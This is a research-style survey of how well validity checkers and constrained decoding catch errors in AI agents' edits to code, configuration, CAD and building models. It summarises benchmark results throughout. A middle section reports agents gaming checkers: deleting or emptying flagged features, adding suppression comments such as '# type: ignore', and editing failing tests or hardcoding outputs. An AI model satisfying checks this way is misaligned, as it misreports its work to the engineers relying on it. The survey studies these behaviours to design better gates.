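Facebook's 2015 account of its own configuration system distinguishes obvious errors, such as typos, from subtle errors and from valid changes that expose a bug in the program that reads them. Suppose an engineer correctly raises a limit from 100 to 200, but the program crashes at any value above 128. The new value is legal and intended, so a check of the file and the request would pass it, and only running or fixing the program would help.

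*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that obvious errors made up 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* says that more than half were subtle and "valid" ones. These figures are second-hand and cover three months at one company, but they agree fairly well with the split that Yin and colleagues found.

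Both sets of figures come from sorting errors by kind. They show how many errors a complete set of rules could have caught. The existing rules may have caught far fewer. Facebook's typos caused serious incidents after passing code review and testing.

Xu and colleagues read the source code of six widely used systems to count the settings for backup, error handling and recovery from failure that were not checked at startup. In MySQL, 6 of 43 such settings had no startup check. In HDFS, a distributed file system, 41 of 44 had none. A mistake in an unchecked setting can go unnoticed until the system needs that setting. At a large storage company, errors that surfaced late in this way made up 48% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones.

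In one incident, a setting in the web proxy Squid pointed to a program that didn't exist. Squid used the program only when rotating its log files, so Squid ran for days before the error appeared. It then hung for more than seven hours, and diagnosing the problem took 48 hours. The developers added a startup check that the file exists, but the check accepts a file of the wrong type or one that Squid has no permission to run.

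Xu and colleagues built PCheck, a tool that derives such checks from the program itself. It finds the instructions that will eventually use each setting, runs a copy of them at startup with their side effects blocked, and reports any failure. PCheck caught over 75% of 58 delayed errors. The sample favours the method, because every error in it would later make the program fail, and 37 of the 58 had not been reported before. If a setting names the wrong backup folder but that folder exists and is writable, the copied instructions will run without failing, so PCheck will report nothing.

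### Errors that never enter the sample

A retrospective study includes only errors that someone saved, found and fixed. Programmers catch many mistakes earlier, when the code crashes or a colleague spots the problem. Gao and colleagues therefore describe their 15% as an underestimate. They expect the bugs that survive testing and review to be mainly misunderstandings of what the program should do, which no type checker can detect.

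Counting only the bugs in the public record can greatly understate how many mistakes a type checker would catch. Suppose programmers make 100 mistakes, 50 of which break a type rule. These 50 tend to crash the program quickly, so tests and reviews remove 45 of them, but only 20 of the other 50. That leaves 35 bugs in the public record, 5 of which break a type rule. A type checker would have caught only 14% of the recorded bugs (5 of 35), although it would have flagged half of the original mistakes.

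The more relevant number depends on what else protects the artifact. If a team already tests and reviews everything, the 45 early mistakes would have been harmless anyway, and the checker mainly saves time. If an agent's edit goes into use straight after passing the checker, the 50% is the better estimate.

The same bias may partly explain why illegal values were so common among configuration errors. Xu and colleagues note that system administrators usually test a new configuration much less than programmers test code, so more of the simple mistakes remain to be counted. The comparison is rough, because the type-checker studies ran real tools, whereas Yin and colleagues sorted errors by kind. Schematics and CAD files often have no automatic tests either, which is a reason to expect rates closer to those for configuration.

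### Where the rates are too generous

The people who annotated the JavaScript and Python bugs already knew where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it. Gao and colleagues defend this by arguing that a team using a type checker all along would already have annotated most of its code, but many teams haven't annotated theirs. Oh and Oh (2024), in *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, ran four popular checkers on 68 known type errors without adding annotations. Together, the checkers caught only 16, even though all 68 were the kind of error that type checkers are meant to find.

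When a type checker can't work out a variable's type, it usually assigns the type "any", which turns off most checks on that variable, much as "bidirectional" does for pins in KiCad. Better inference can catch some of the errors this misses. A tool that Oh and Oh designed after studying these 68 errors caught 34 of them. A catch rate measured on engineering files with every pin and limit fully declared would similarly overstate what the checker catches on ordinary files.

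The studies also don't account for the problems caused by irrelevant warnings. The three Java detectors caught 27 bugs but issued 5,247 warnings. Some of the other warnings may have pointed to real problems, but a gate that rejected an edit for any warning would reject many sound edits. Developers also tend to stop using tools that raise many false alarms. Counting only the warnings that an edit introduces would help, since many of the 5,247 presumably concerned older code.

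Finally, the studies don't cover what happens after the checker flags an error. If the agent resubmits half of the refused edits in a form that is valid but still wrong, a catch rate of 15% reduces the harmful share of accepted edits by only 7.5%.

### Do the rates carry over to AI agents?

The catch rates for human errors apply to agents only if agents make roughly the same mix of mistakes as people, and the evidence on whether they do is inconsistent. A schema check easily catches errors such as the invented properties in the IaCGen templates, but it would catch almost none of the small model's failed edits to building models, because nearly all of those edits were valid.

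Experienced developers seem to make much the same mix of errors as less experienced ones. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in experience between developers who introduced type-related defects and those who introduced other defects. But an agent's mistakes may have different causes, such as recalling an outdated version of a file format.

Agents also work differently from humans. Many coding agents run compilers and linters as they work and fix errors before submitting, and type-constrained generation applies the rules while the model is writing. Both should remove rule-breaking errors early. The edits that reach a gate at the end of such a process would mostly follow the rules but still be wrong, so the gate would have a low catch rate even if the same rules had prevented many errors earlier. More of the simple mistakes would reach a gate that checks every draft.

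However, people may filter agents' work less thoroughly than the developers in the older studies filtered their own. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 sets of changes that four coding agents had proposed to public software projects by August 2025. Developers accepted 6,819 of them, on average 74.1% without modification. They accepted some without running the project's automatic checks, and occasional contributors did this more often. Simple errors that a test would have exposed can then survive, which leaves more for a validity checker to catch.

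The study has no comparison group of human-written changes, so it can't show whether the agents' errors differed in kind from human errors. The agents it covers are also much weaker than current ones. Better agents will probably make fewer mistakes of every kind, but *c* depends on the proportion of each kind. If agents learn to follow formats faster than they learn to understand requests, *c* will fall.

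A team can measure *c* for its own agents by the same method. It would collect the agent edits it later had to undo, run the checker on each, and have an engineer judge whether the error message identifies the real fault. Also keeping the drafts that the agent or a reviewer threw away would avoid the bias towards errors that survive.

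## Controlled experiments on agents with and without a checker

In a controlled experiment, researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without a checker and compare the finished work, including any new errors the model makes while satisfying the checker. This can show what an agent does after a checker refuses its edit, which a study of old errors can't. Most of these experiments use program code or short structured messages, not schematics or CAD models. Depending on the experiment, the checker acts on every piece of text as the model writes it, tests each edit, or reviews a finished set of changes.

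### Forcing well-formed output

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. *Constrained decoding* adds a check to this loop:

1. A grammar, often compiled from a schema, works out which tokens could come next in a valid file, given the text so far.
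2. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one again.
3. It picks one of the remaining tokens and appends it.
4. The loop repeats, and the model can stop only once the text is complete and valid.

If the model finishes within its length limit, its output always fits the grammar. Suppose a model is setting the resistor R1 from the voltage regulator example. It has written `{"R1_ohms": `, and the schema requires a number next. The model assigns a 60% probability to a quotation mark, which would start the text `"31.6k"`, 30% to the digit 3 and 10% to the digit 5. The grammar rules out the quotation mark, so the probabilities of the two digits rise to 75% and 25%. If the model now writes 31600, the constraint has turned an unusable answer into a correct one. If it writes 31.6, the value is a thousand times too small, but it is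 a valid number and a schema without a range accepts it. The grammar also still allows the wrong value 52300. The model gets no error message, whereas an agent does when a gate refuses its edit.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a receipt into JSON, a text format for structured data. Without constraints, the models' output fitted the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks. When a grammar constrained the output, all five models' output fitted it on every task, and content accuracy rose in the four models that had room to improve. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text or with a dollar sign, but they gave the correct numbers when the grammar required numbers.

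Errors of meaning remained under constraints. One task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model called only the search function, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. A slightly larger model made both calls under constraints, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring tested only whether each required field was present. With so few tasks, the averages are rough, and the individual failures are more informative.

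Results were worse on tasks that required more reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

| Outcome | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
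| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

Enforcing the schema replaced practically all the invalid answers with wrong ones, so *w*, the share of refused edits that come back valid but wrong in the earlier filtering arithmetic, was close to 1. Without the schema, a program could have rejected the 38.5% of answers that were invalid and asked again. Ray's explanation is that small models need to write out intermediate steps, which compete with a rigid format. But one of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the schema. Its share of valid answers rose by 53 points and its share of valid but wrong answers by 37, so its share of correct answers rose by about 16 points.

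Ray also tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on turning 200 requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the software enforced the schema, although its output was 100% valid in both cases. Of the 104 failures with the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry of 180 minutes. It is unclear why the constraint affected durations so strongly, since the model filled in the same fields both times. The test covered only one model and one task, so the size of the loss may not carry over to others.

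Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and applying the format afterwards. In a smaller test with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately, using larger models and school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The task and schema were the same for all three models, so a team can't predict this loss from the schema alone.

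Verma measured tool calls, which are closer to what an editing agent does. Verma counted a call as correct if it named the right function with the right arguments.

| Model | Valid calls, unconstrained | Correct calls, unconstrained | Correct calls, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

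The schema changed nothing for the two models that already wrote valid calls. It made another 15.5% of Qwen3-8B's calls valid, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points. In a separate test with no suitable function available, Mistral-7B still called a function 54% of the time. A call schema doesn't prevent this, because it describes what a call must look like, not when to make one.

All of these models are much weaker than current agents, and stronger models break formats less often. The largest model in Chavan's test had only 4 billion parameters, yet it produced valid output on all 14 tasks without constraints. Forcing the format therefore probably helps current agents little, except on rare or complicated file formats.

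### Forcing well-typed code

A grammar for program code can enforce syntax rules such as matching brackets, but it can't detect most of the errors that stop generated code from compiling. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from the models they tested were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors.

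An ordinary type checker can't guide a model token by token, because it checks complete programs and would reject nearly every half-written line. Mündler and colleagues built a checker that determines whether the text so far could still become a well-typed program. In one example, the code so far is `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. One of the models continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but leaves the argument with the wrong type. To find a legal continuation, the checker searches a graph whose points are types and whose links are operations that turn one type into another. It finds that `.toString()` turns a number into text, so it allows that continuation and blocks `, 10)`.

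When models wrote new code or translated it from another language, this method cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. The number rose more, by 37% on average, when models repaired code that didn't compile.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on the same six models, using 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting with ten runs of each. In 22 of the 24, the models produced significantly more working programs without the constraint. At the lowest randomness setting, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

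Biagiola and colleagues blame false rejects. The checker covers only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid code, such as code that refers to something defined later in the file. When the checker blocks the model's most likely continuation, the model has to take an unlikely one, and the rest of the program can degenerate into rambling code that hits the time or length limit. In the Qwen example, only 3.5% of attempts hit a limit, so most of the ten-point loss must have come from programs that finished but failed.

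When the grammar accepted every valid program, constrained decoding raised the number of working programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. With incomplete grammars, the number fell by as much as 97%. A team that writes its own grammar for a CAD or schematic format could easily leave out a legal but uncommon feature. A gate with the same gap would reject some sound edits, but the agent or an engineer would see the rejection, whereas constrained decoding would rule out the feature without any visible sign.

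### Checking each edit

A checker can instead wait until the agent has proposed a complete edit. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this for program code. When the agent replaces a range of lines in a file, a linter checks the result. If the linter finds a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the tool discards the edit, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again. Retry loops for Terraform files work in much the same way.

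Yang and colleagues measured the linter's effect with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects that uses tests to judge fixes. The agent solved 54 tasks (18.0%) with an edit command and the linter, 45 (15.0%) with the edit command alone, and 31 (10.3%) with only ordinary shell commands for changing files. The edit command therefore appears to have helped more (14 extra tasks) than the linter (9), though chance may have played some part in differences this small.

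In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the linter refused at least one of the agent's edits. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed first try. The refusals may not have caused this drop, because difficult edits are also more likely to fail the first time. Yang and colleagues used another model to classify the unsolved tasks by cause. It attributed about half to code that was wrong or too narrow, which a linter rarely detects, and 23% to chains of failed edits.

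The agents in SWE-agent selected code by line number. *CODESTRUCT*, by Kim, Hsu and colleagues, describes a more recent system from Amazon that lets agents select code by name. Its edit tool parses the file into a tree of classes, functions and statements, finds the function the agent named, and replaces it, deletes it or inserts code after it. The tool then checks the new tree for syntax errors and writes the file only if there are none.

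On 500 SWE-bench tasks, the share that GPT-5 solved rose from 66.0% with text-based tools to 67.2% with CodeStruct. For four of the other five models, the share changed by between −0.2 and +5.0 points. For GPT-5-nano, a small model, it rose from 19.6% to 40.4%. GPT-5-nano ended 233 tasks without producing any valid change when it used text-based tools, compared with 36 when it used CodeStruct. Its failed edits rose by 20% because it kept trying instead of stopping.

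These results don't isolate the syntax check, because Kim and colleagues removed the whole edit tool. That lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.4 points and Qwen3-32B's by 3.2. Removing the tool for reading code by name lowered the scores more, by 5.2 and 7.8 points. The check alone probably accounts for only a small part of CodeStruct's benefit.

How much a linter can catch also depends on the language. Java linters skip many errors because the Java compiler catches them. The editing tool in *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* (Ganhotra, Serhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs several checks in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. It checks the format of the proposed edit, looks for the text to be replaced, runs a linter on a copy in memory, and then runs the compiler in an isolated environment. The agent receives the first failure as an error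 message, and editing ends once every check passes.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent averaged only 1.7 editing steps per task, so its edits usually passed within one or two tries. But its final changes resolved only 43 of 128 issues. Presumably, most of the other 85 changes compiled but were wrong, often because the agent had edited the wrong part of the project.

A syntax check is especially likely to miss a mistaken deletion. In CodeStruct, an agent can remove a function by giving only its name, and the remaining file usually still parses.

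### An agent repairing rule violations

In the most detailed recent experiment, *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) found that deletion was common. Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project reviews before accepting, for ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Each pull request added a small feature. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted defects, and five were correct. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a rule of the project, for example that code for storing data must not depend on code for web pages, or that every new command must come with a test.

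Three Claude models of different sizes worked on the pull requests through the coding agent Claude Code. In one condition, the agent was only told to review the changes and fix any problems. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no solution. If violations remained after the first attempt, the agent could make one more. CodeAssure also warned the agent if it had removed a file that the pull request added, and Wynter ran a third condition with this deletion check turned off. Every model attempted every pull request five times in each condition, for a total of 125 runs on defective pull requests per model in each condition.

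A run counted as a repair only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. The table gives the share of runs that counted as repairs and, in brackets, the number in which the agent eliminated the defect by removing the feature.

| Model | Working alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% (13) | 54% (19) | 69% (7) |
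| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% (31) | 70% (29) | 90% (2) |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% (44) | 85% (17) | 93% (0) |

CodeAssure belongs to Wynter's company. To limit bias, Wynter wrote the defects and the scoring rules before any agent ran, used a scoring program that doesn't rely on the checker, and published the outcome of every run. However, the same team built the scoring program and the checker, and the full records are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

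The design also favours the checker, because Wynter had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke. It flagged all 31 defects. Nine free tools in their standard configuration together found 8, of which the Rust compiler and its linter found 6. The tools had no rules for most of the other 23. So the experiment shows how agents respond when the checker has the relevant rule, but it can't show how often that is the case and gives no estimate of *c*.

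Agents needed the checker's findings mostly for rules that they couldn't infer from the code. Without the findings, all three models repaired nearly every defect visible in the code, but each repaired violations of rules about a project's structure in at most 19 of 45 runs. With the findings, they repaired these violations in 35 to 45 of the 45 runs. General advice from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, didn't significantly change the repair rate of the two models that received it.

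The results also give a rough value for *w*. With findings but no deletion check, Sonnet removed the defect in 121 of 125 runs. Only 87 of those 121 were acceptable repairs, so 28% were wrong in some other way. The deletion check reduced this share to 6%. For Haiku it fell from 38% to 25%, and for Fable from 15% to 7%. Many of the remaining failures were Rust or C++ code that didn't compile, which the agents couldn't have noticed because they had no compiler. Giving them one would probably lower the figures further.

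In one case, the checker made the result worse. A pull request had added a required input to a function and left four calls to that function without it. The checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and the checker then reported no problems. Without the checker, Haiku fixed all four calls in every run. An agent may treat a checker's findings as a complete list, so a gap in the checker's rules can also keep the agent from looking further.

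On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone usually changed the code. Haiku edited it in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other 5. With the checker, which reported no problems, no agent changed any code in 75 runs. The instructions may explain much of this difference. The agents working alone were told to review the changes and fix any problems, which suggests that there are some, whereas those with the checker were told to fix its findings, and there were none.

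### Satisfying a checker without doing the work

An agent told to fix the problems that a pull request introduces can follow the instruction literally by deleting the feature. Similarly, if a rule forbids a certain dependency, deleting the file that contains it trivially satisfies the rule. If Wynter had counted only whether the defect was gone, Fable working alone would have scored 80% instead of 45%. An agent editing engineering files can take the same shortcut. It can clear an electrical error by deleting the component that causes it, or end a conflict between two tables by dropping the link between them.

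CodeAssure's deletion check, a transition check, stopped most of the deletions it was written for but missed similar ones. In one run, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the check didn't cover. In 21 Python runs, across all conditions, the agent kept the file but removed a feature that tested incoming data. The feature relied on a forbidden import, so removing it also removed the import, but nothing else in the program tested the data. Eight of these runs had the deletion check on.

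An agent can also leave the faulty part in place and silence the check. In Python, the comment `# type: ignore` makes a type checker skip a line. In TypeScript, declaring a value as "any" switches off most checks on it. In KiCad, adding the `PWR_FLAG` symbol to a net that has no power source silences an electrical rule. Wynter cites earlier work in which coding agents edited or deleted failing tests, or wrote the expected output directly into the program. An agent may become more likely to do such things if its developers also train it on a checker's results.

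A gate can catch many of these tricks by comparing the file before and after the edit and looking for new suppression comments, looser types and missing parts. It can't reject all such changes, because some suppressions correct a false reject and some users do ask for something to be deleted. Someone other than the agent should approve those changes, as Clark and Wilson's separation of duties would require. The agent should also be unable to change the rules. In Wynter's experiment, it could read the projects' rule files but not edit them.

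How often agents take such shortcuts depends on the model, but not simply on its size. In Wynter's experiment, when the models worked alone, the largest removed the feature most often, in 35% of runs, compared with 10% for the smallest. When the models had findings but no deletion check, the largest removed it least often, in 14% of runs, and the medium model most often, in 23%. A team therefore can't assume that a larger or more expensive model needs a weaker gate.

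Tests that count how often models cheat don't necessarily cover the deletion of flagged features, because each test defines cheating differently. In its own tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the models' records may miss cases. NIST's definition includes solving a test task with information the agent wasn't meant to have, even though this can produce a good edit. Deleting a flagged feature may not count as cheating if nobody told the agent to keep it, so a model with a low cheating rate may still delete features to satisfy a checker.

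## Test results for CAD and building models

Most of the experiments on agents and checkers used program code, where a compiler can reject a bad edit. In mechanical design, the nearest equivalent to a compiler is the *geometry kernel*, the part of a CAD program that computes solid shapes. A kernel stores a part as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which lists the part's faces, edges and corners and records which of them meet. The kernel can test whether the faces close into a solid without gaps, whether each operation in the part's history still works after a change, and whether the result is still valid after export to a standard file format such as STEP.

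A kernel has no information about what the part is for. If a bracket's mounting holes are 5 mm too far apart for the motor it should hold, the bracket is still a valid solid.

### Valid solids that miss their requirements

Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*, measured how often a valid solid is also a correct part. They gave eight AI models descriptions and pictures of 300 mechanical parts, and each model wrote a program to build each part. The tests have four levels:

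- **L0:** The program runs and produces a valid solid, which can be exported to STEP and read back in.
- **L1:** The solid meets the stated requirements for overall size and for the number, size and position of its holes. Where they apply, it also meets three manufacturing rules: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and no hole deeper than eight times its width.
- **L2:** When a named dimension changes, the right feature changes with it and protected features stay the same.
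- **L3:** In a simulation, the part bends and carries stress much as a reference part does under the same load. This level covers 164 of the parts.

Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids, but only 432 of those met the requirements. The other 58.1% of the valid solids broke at least one requirement.

The kernel check (L0) was still useful. It caught 1,370 of the 1,968 programs that failed L0 or L1, or 70%. That makes *c* about 0.7 in the earlier filtering arithmetic, much higher than the catch rates for human errors in program code. But the models date from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had one attempt each, with reasoning off or at the minimum. A current agent would run its program, see the error and fix it. That would remove many of the failures that L0 catches but few of the 598 that passed L0 and failed L1, so *c* would fall.

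Passing L1 doesn't guarantee a good part either, because the manufacturing rules don't cover tolerances, surface finish or whether a cutting tool can reach the feature.

Some faults show up only when someone changes a dimension. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program whose solid passed L0 and L1, but the parameter it declared for the size of a chamfer (a bevelled edge) had no effect, so six different values gave identical solids. In another case, a program for a flange wrongly linked the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes to the parameter for the flange's radius. When the evaluators reduced the radius to its minimum, the part still rebuilt and the simulation still ran, but the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part.

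A checker can find such links by rebuilding the part at several values, provided someone has stated which features should change and which should not. Most faults in the simulation tests could be found without this. Only 22 of 435 comparable cases switched between pass and fail when the parameter moved away from its default value.

The simulation results also show that finishing a simulation is weak evidence that its results are acceptable. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts, but 554 attempts finished with stresses or deformations that broke a limit or disagreed with the reference.

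Models did better at editing an existing part than at building a new one. An edit passed if the part rebuilt, showed the requested change and kept the protected features. Between 59.3% and 72.3% of edits passed, depending on the model, compared with 5.0% to 30.0% of new parts at L1. The edits were small, such as changing one length or radius. For parts from one source, 247 of 248 edits passed when the part's history only added one independent body. When the history joined bodies, cut into them or created several, the pass rate fell to between 40.2% and 45.8%.

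Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could work out how two parts fit together. For each of 120 pairs, the model had to pick the faces or edges that meet and the type of joint, such as a hinge or a slide. Six of the eight models always answered in the correct format, but the models' first choices matched the recorded joint in only 10.0% to 23.3% of cases. Some of the other answers may also be workable, because the records contain only the joints that designers used.

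### Newer CAD systems

Agents that can run and repair their own work do better on some tasks, but editing remains hard. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) of the AI company gNucleus AI report results from 24 September 2026 for 13 combinations of model and agent software. The agents build parts in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. Each part gets one score for how closely its shape matches a reference and another for how many of the specified dimensions are right. The overall score combines the two and is zero if either is zero.

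Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, had the highest average score, 61.03%. On the 30 tasks in which the agent builds a part and then edits it, the highest average was 44.37%, from GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. On five of these tasks, all 13 systems scored zero. These averages don't show what share of edits were correct. They also can't be compared directly with the CADEngBench editing rates, because an agent also loses points for building the first version wrongly.

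Of 1,300 runs, 393 scored zero, but only 30 of those ended in an error or without a file. Nearly all the others produced a file that failed the tests of shape or dimensions. An ordinary validity checker could have rejected some of these files because they broke structural rules, for example by containing more than one solid.

Two tasks show why both scores are needed. On a trussed plate with 86 specified dimensions, eight systems partly matched the shape but got between 12 and 80 of the dimensions wrong or left them out. On a connector with 44 dimensions, two systems got every dimension right but scored only 0.265 out of 1 for shape. The shape score is strict because its volume component falls to zero at an error of 1%, so the connectors may have been closer to the correct shape than 0.265 suggests.

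In *ReliCAD*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) put checks inside the agent's loop. Their system uses GPT-5.5 to turn the request into a written specification, builds the part, and then compares it with the specification, using the kernel's output and pictures of the part. If something doesn't match, the system makes up to three repairs. They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the volume shared by the result and the reference divided by the total volume they cover together.

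On 300 edits that Zheng and colleagues created, 99.7% of the results were valid, with an average overlap of 90.6%. On 100 edits from an older collection, 98% were valid, but the average overlap was only 63.4%. The instructions in the older collection were often vague enough to allow several correct results, but the scoring accepted only one. The lower overlap therefore reflects both real mistakes and reasonable alternative readings, and the validity rate doesn't detect either.

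The extra checks mostly removed invalid parts. In a test on generating 1,000 new parts, a version of the system that checked only pictures produced 92.3% valid parts, with an average overlap of 85.9% among the valid ones. The full system produced 99.8% valid parts, with an average overlap of 87.5%. Codex, using the same model and the same modelling commands, already reached 98.5% and 85.8%.

Sun and Sha (2026) also found in *LLM4CAD-Editor* that vague instructions lowered accuracy. They trained a model to edit parts written in a simple design language and tested it with three kinds of instructions.

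| Instruction | Output that parses | Average overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| States the new value | 96.3% | 0.935 |
| Names the operation | 93.3% | 0.871 |
| States only the purpose | 90.9% | 0.708 |

An instruction may state only a purpose, such as making a part stronger. Overlap is a harsh measure for such instructions because many designs would satisfy them. Sun and Sha therefore also had a small language model judge these edits from pictures, and it rated 82% of them as satisfying the instruction. That figure depends on the judge, which could easily miss a wrong dimension in a picture.

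Overlap can be too lenient as well. If the task is to move one small hole in a large plate, the unedited plate overlaps almost perfectly with the correct answer. Shape scores can also fail to detect missing parts. *CRAFT* (Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates parts and then checks that every requested component is present. Switching that check off slightly improved the shape scores. Rafi and colleagues conclude that the scores don't capture completeness, although the result would look the same if the check wasn't helping.

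### A specification for each building edit

The most detailed measurements come from IfcGym, the test environment in which Zhang and colleagues built their intent, dependency and preservation checks for building models. Each task has a specification that the agent never sees. It has four parts:

- the elements that the instruction is about
- the elements that are allowed to change
- the requested change, with its numbers
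- the elements that must follow, each with a rule

For the earlier example of moving a wall by 0.75 m, the specification allows five elements to change: the wall, an opening in it, a room beside it and two adjoining walls. It has two rules for the opening and two for the room, but none for the adjoining walls, which don't have to change.

Four checkers then compare the model before and after the edit. Each returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the overall result is their product:

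s = v · i · d · p

Here *v* is validity, *i* intent, *d* dependency and *p* preservation, and *s* is 1 only if all four pass. Zhang and colleagues call this *strict success*. More than one output file can pass, and an agent can produce one that does by any sequence of steps.

The validity checker runs three tests. The edit must add no new schema errors, the kernel must be able to rebuild every element that the edit touched, and no element may contain itself through a chain of other elements. The checker doesn't evaluate the logical rules that the IFC standard attaches to its element types. It doesn't look for elements that collide either, so a wall moved into the middle of a staircase would pass. It also doesn't check building regulations or structural safety.

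The preservation checker is stricter and does not tolerate even small changes. For example, two walls may share one stored cross-section, so an agent that edits it for one wall also changes the other, and the check fails. The checker also compares relationships between elements, because an edit can cut the link between a distant room and its wall without changing either.

### How many failures the validity check catches

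The test set, IfcEditBench, has 1,990 tasks on 13 real building projects. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model passed each check. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of failed tasks that the validity check alone would have stopped.

| Model | Validity | Intent | Dependency | Preservation | All four | Failures stopped by validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
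| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.8% | 19.5% | 56.7% | 97.7% | 16.1% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.8% | 65.6% | 80.9% | 95.7% | 59.4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.0% | 68.3% | 80.4% | 96.4% | 61.1% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 68.0% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.4% | 91.8% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 5% |

The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the strongest, Kimi K3, have nearly the same validity scores, but their intent scores differ by 72 points. A team that saw only the validity results would have little reason to prefer Kimi K3.

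Qwen3.5-9B has a high validity rate mainly because an unchanged file passes, and on 70.3% of all tasks it left the file unchanged when it should have edited it. It used up its 20 permitted rounds of tool calls on 44.6% of tasks, often apparently by inspecting the model repeatedly.

In some failures the agent left the file unchanged, which did no damage, and in others it gave a wrong answer to a task that only asked a question. The remaining failures were harmful or incomplete edits. A validity check would have stopped roughly 9% of these for Kimi K3, the strongest AI model in the table, and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B, with the other AI models in between.

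The share of failures that a validity check would stop also depends on the agent's tools. All the models in the table used ready-made functions for common edits that, for example, copy a shared cross-section before changing it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash used a different published toolkit, MCP4IFC, its invalid results rose from 4.0% to 14.9% of tasks, and the validity check would have stopped about 25% of its failures. The toolkits differ in other ways, but safer editing functions probably leave fewer invalid results for a validity check to catch.

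### Edits that other parts must follow

Zhang and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much has to change besides the target. In the simplest group, the agent changes one property of one element. In the middle group, it moves a wall that borders a room, so the room must change shape. In the hardest group, the wall also joins other walls and must stay connected to them.

| Model | One property | Wall beside a room | Wall joined to others |
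|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.5% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.8% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.4% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The drop is probably due to how IFC stores positions rather than to missing information, since the instructions specified what had to move with the wall. Many files record a door's position relative to its wall, so the door moves with it. But a room has its own outline, and the boundary between room and wall is a separate surface. The agent has to find each of these and move it by the right amount in the right direction. If it misses one, the file still opens and every shape still rebuilds.

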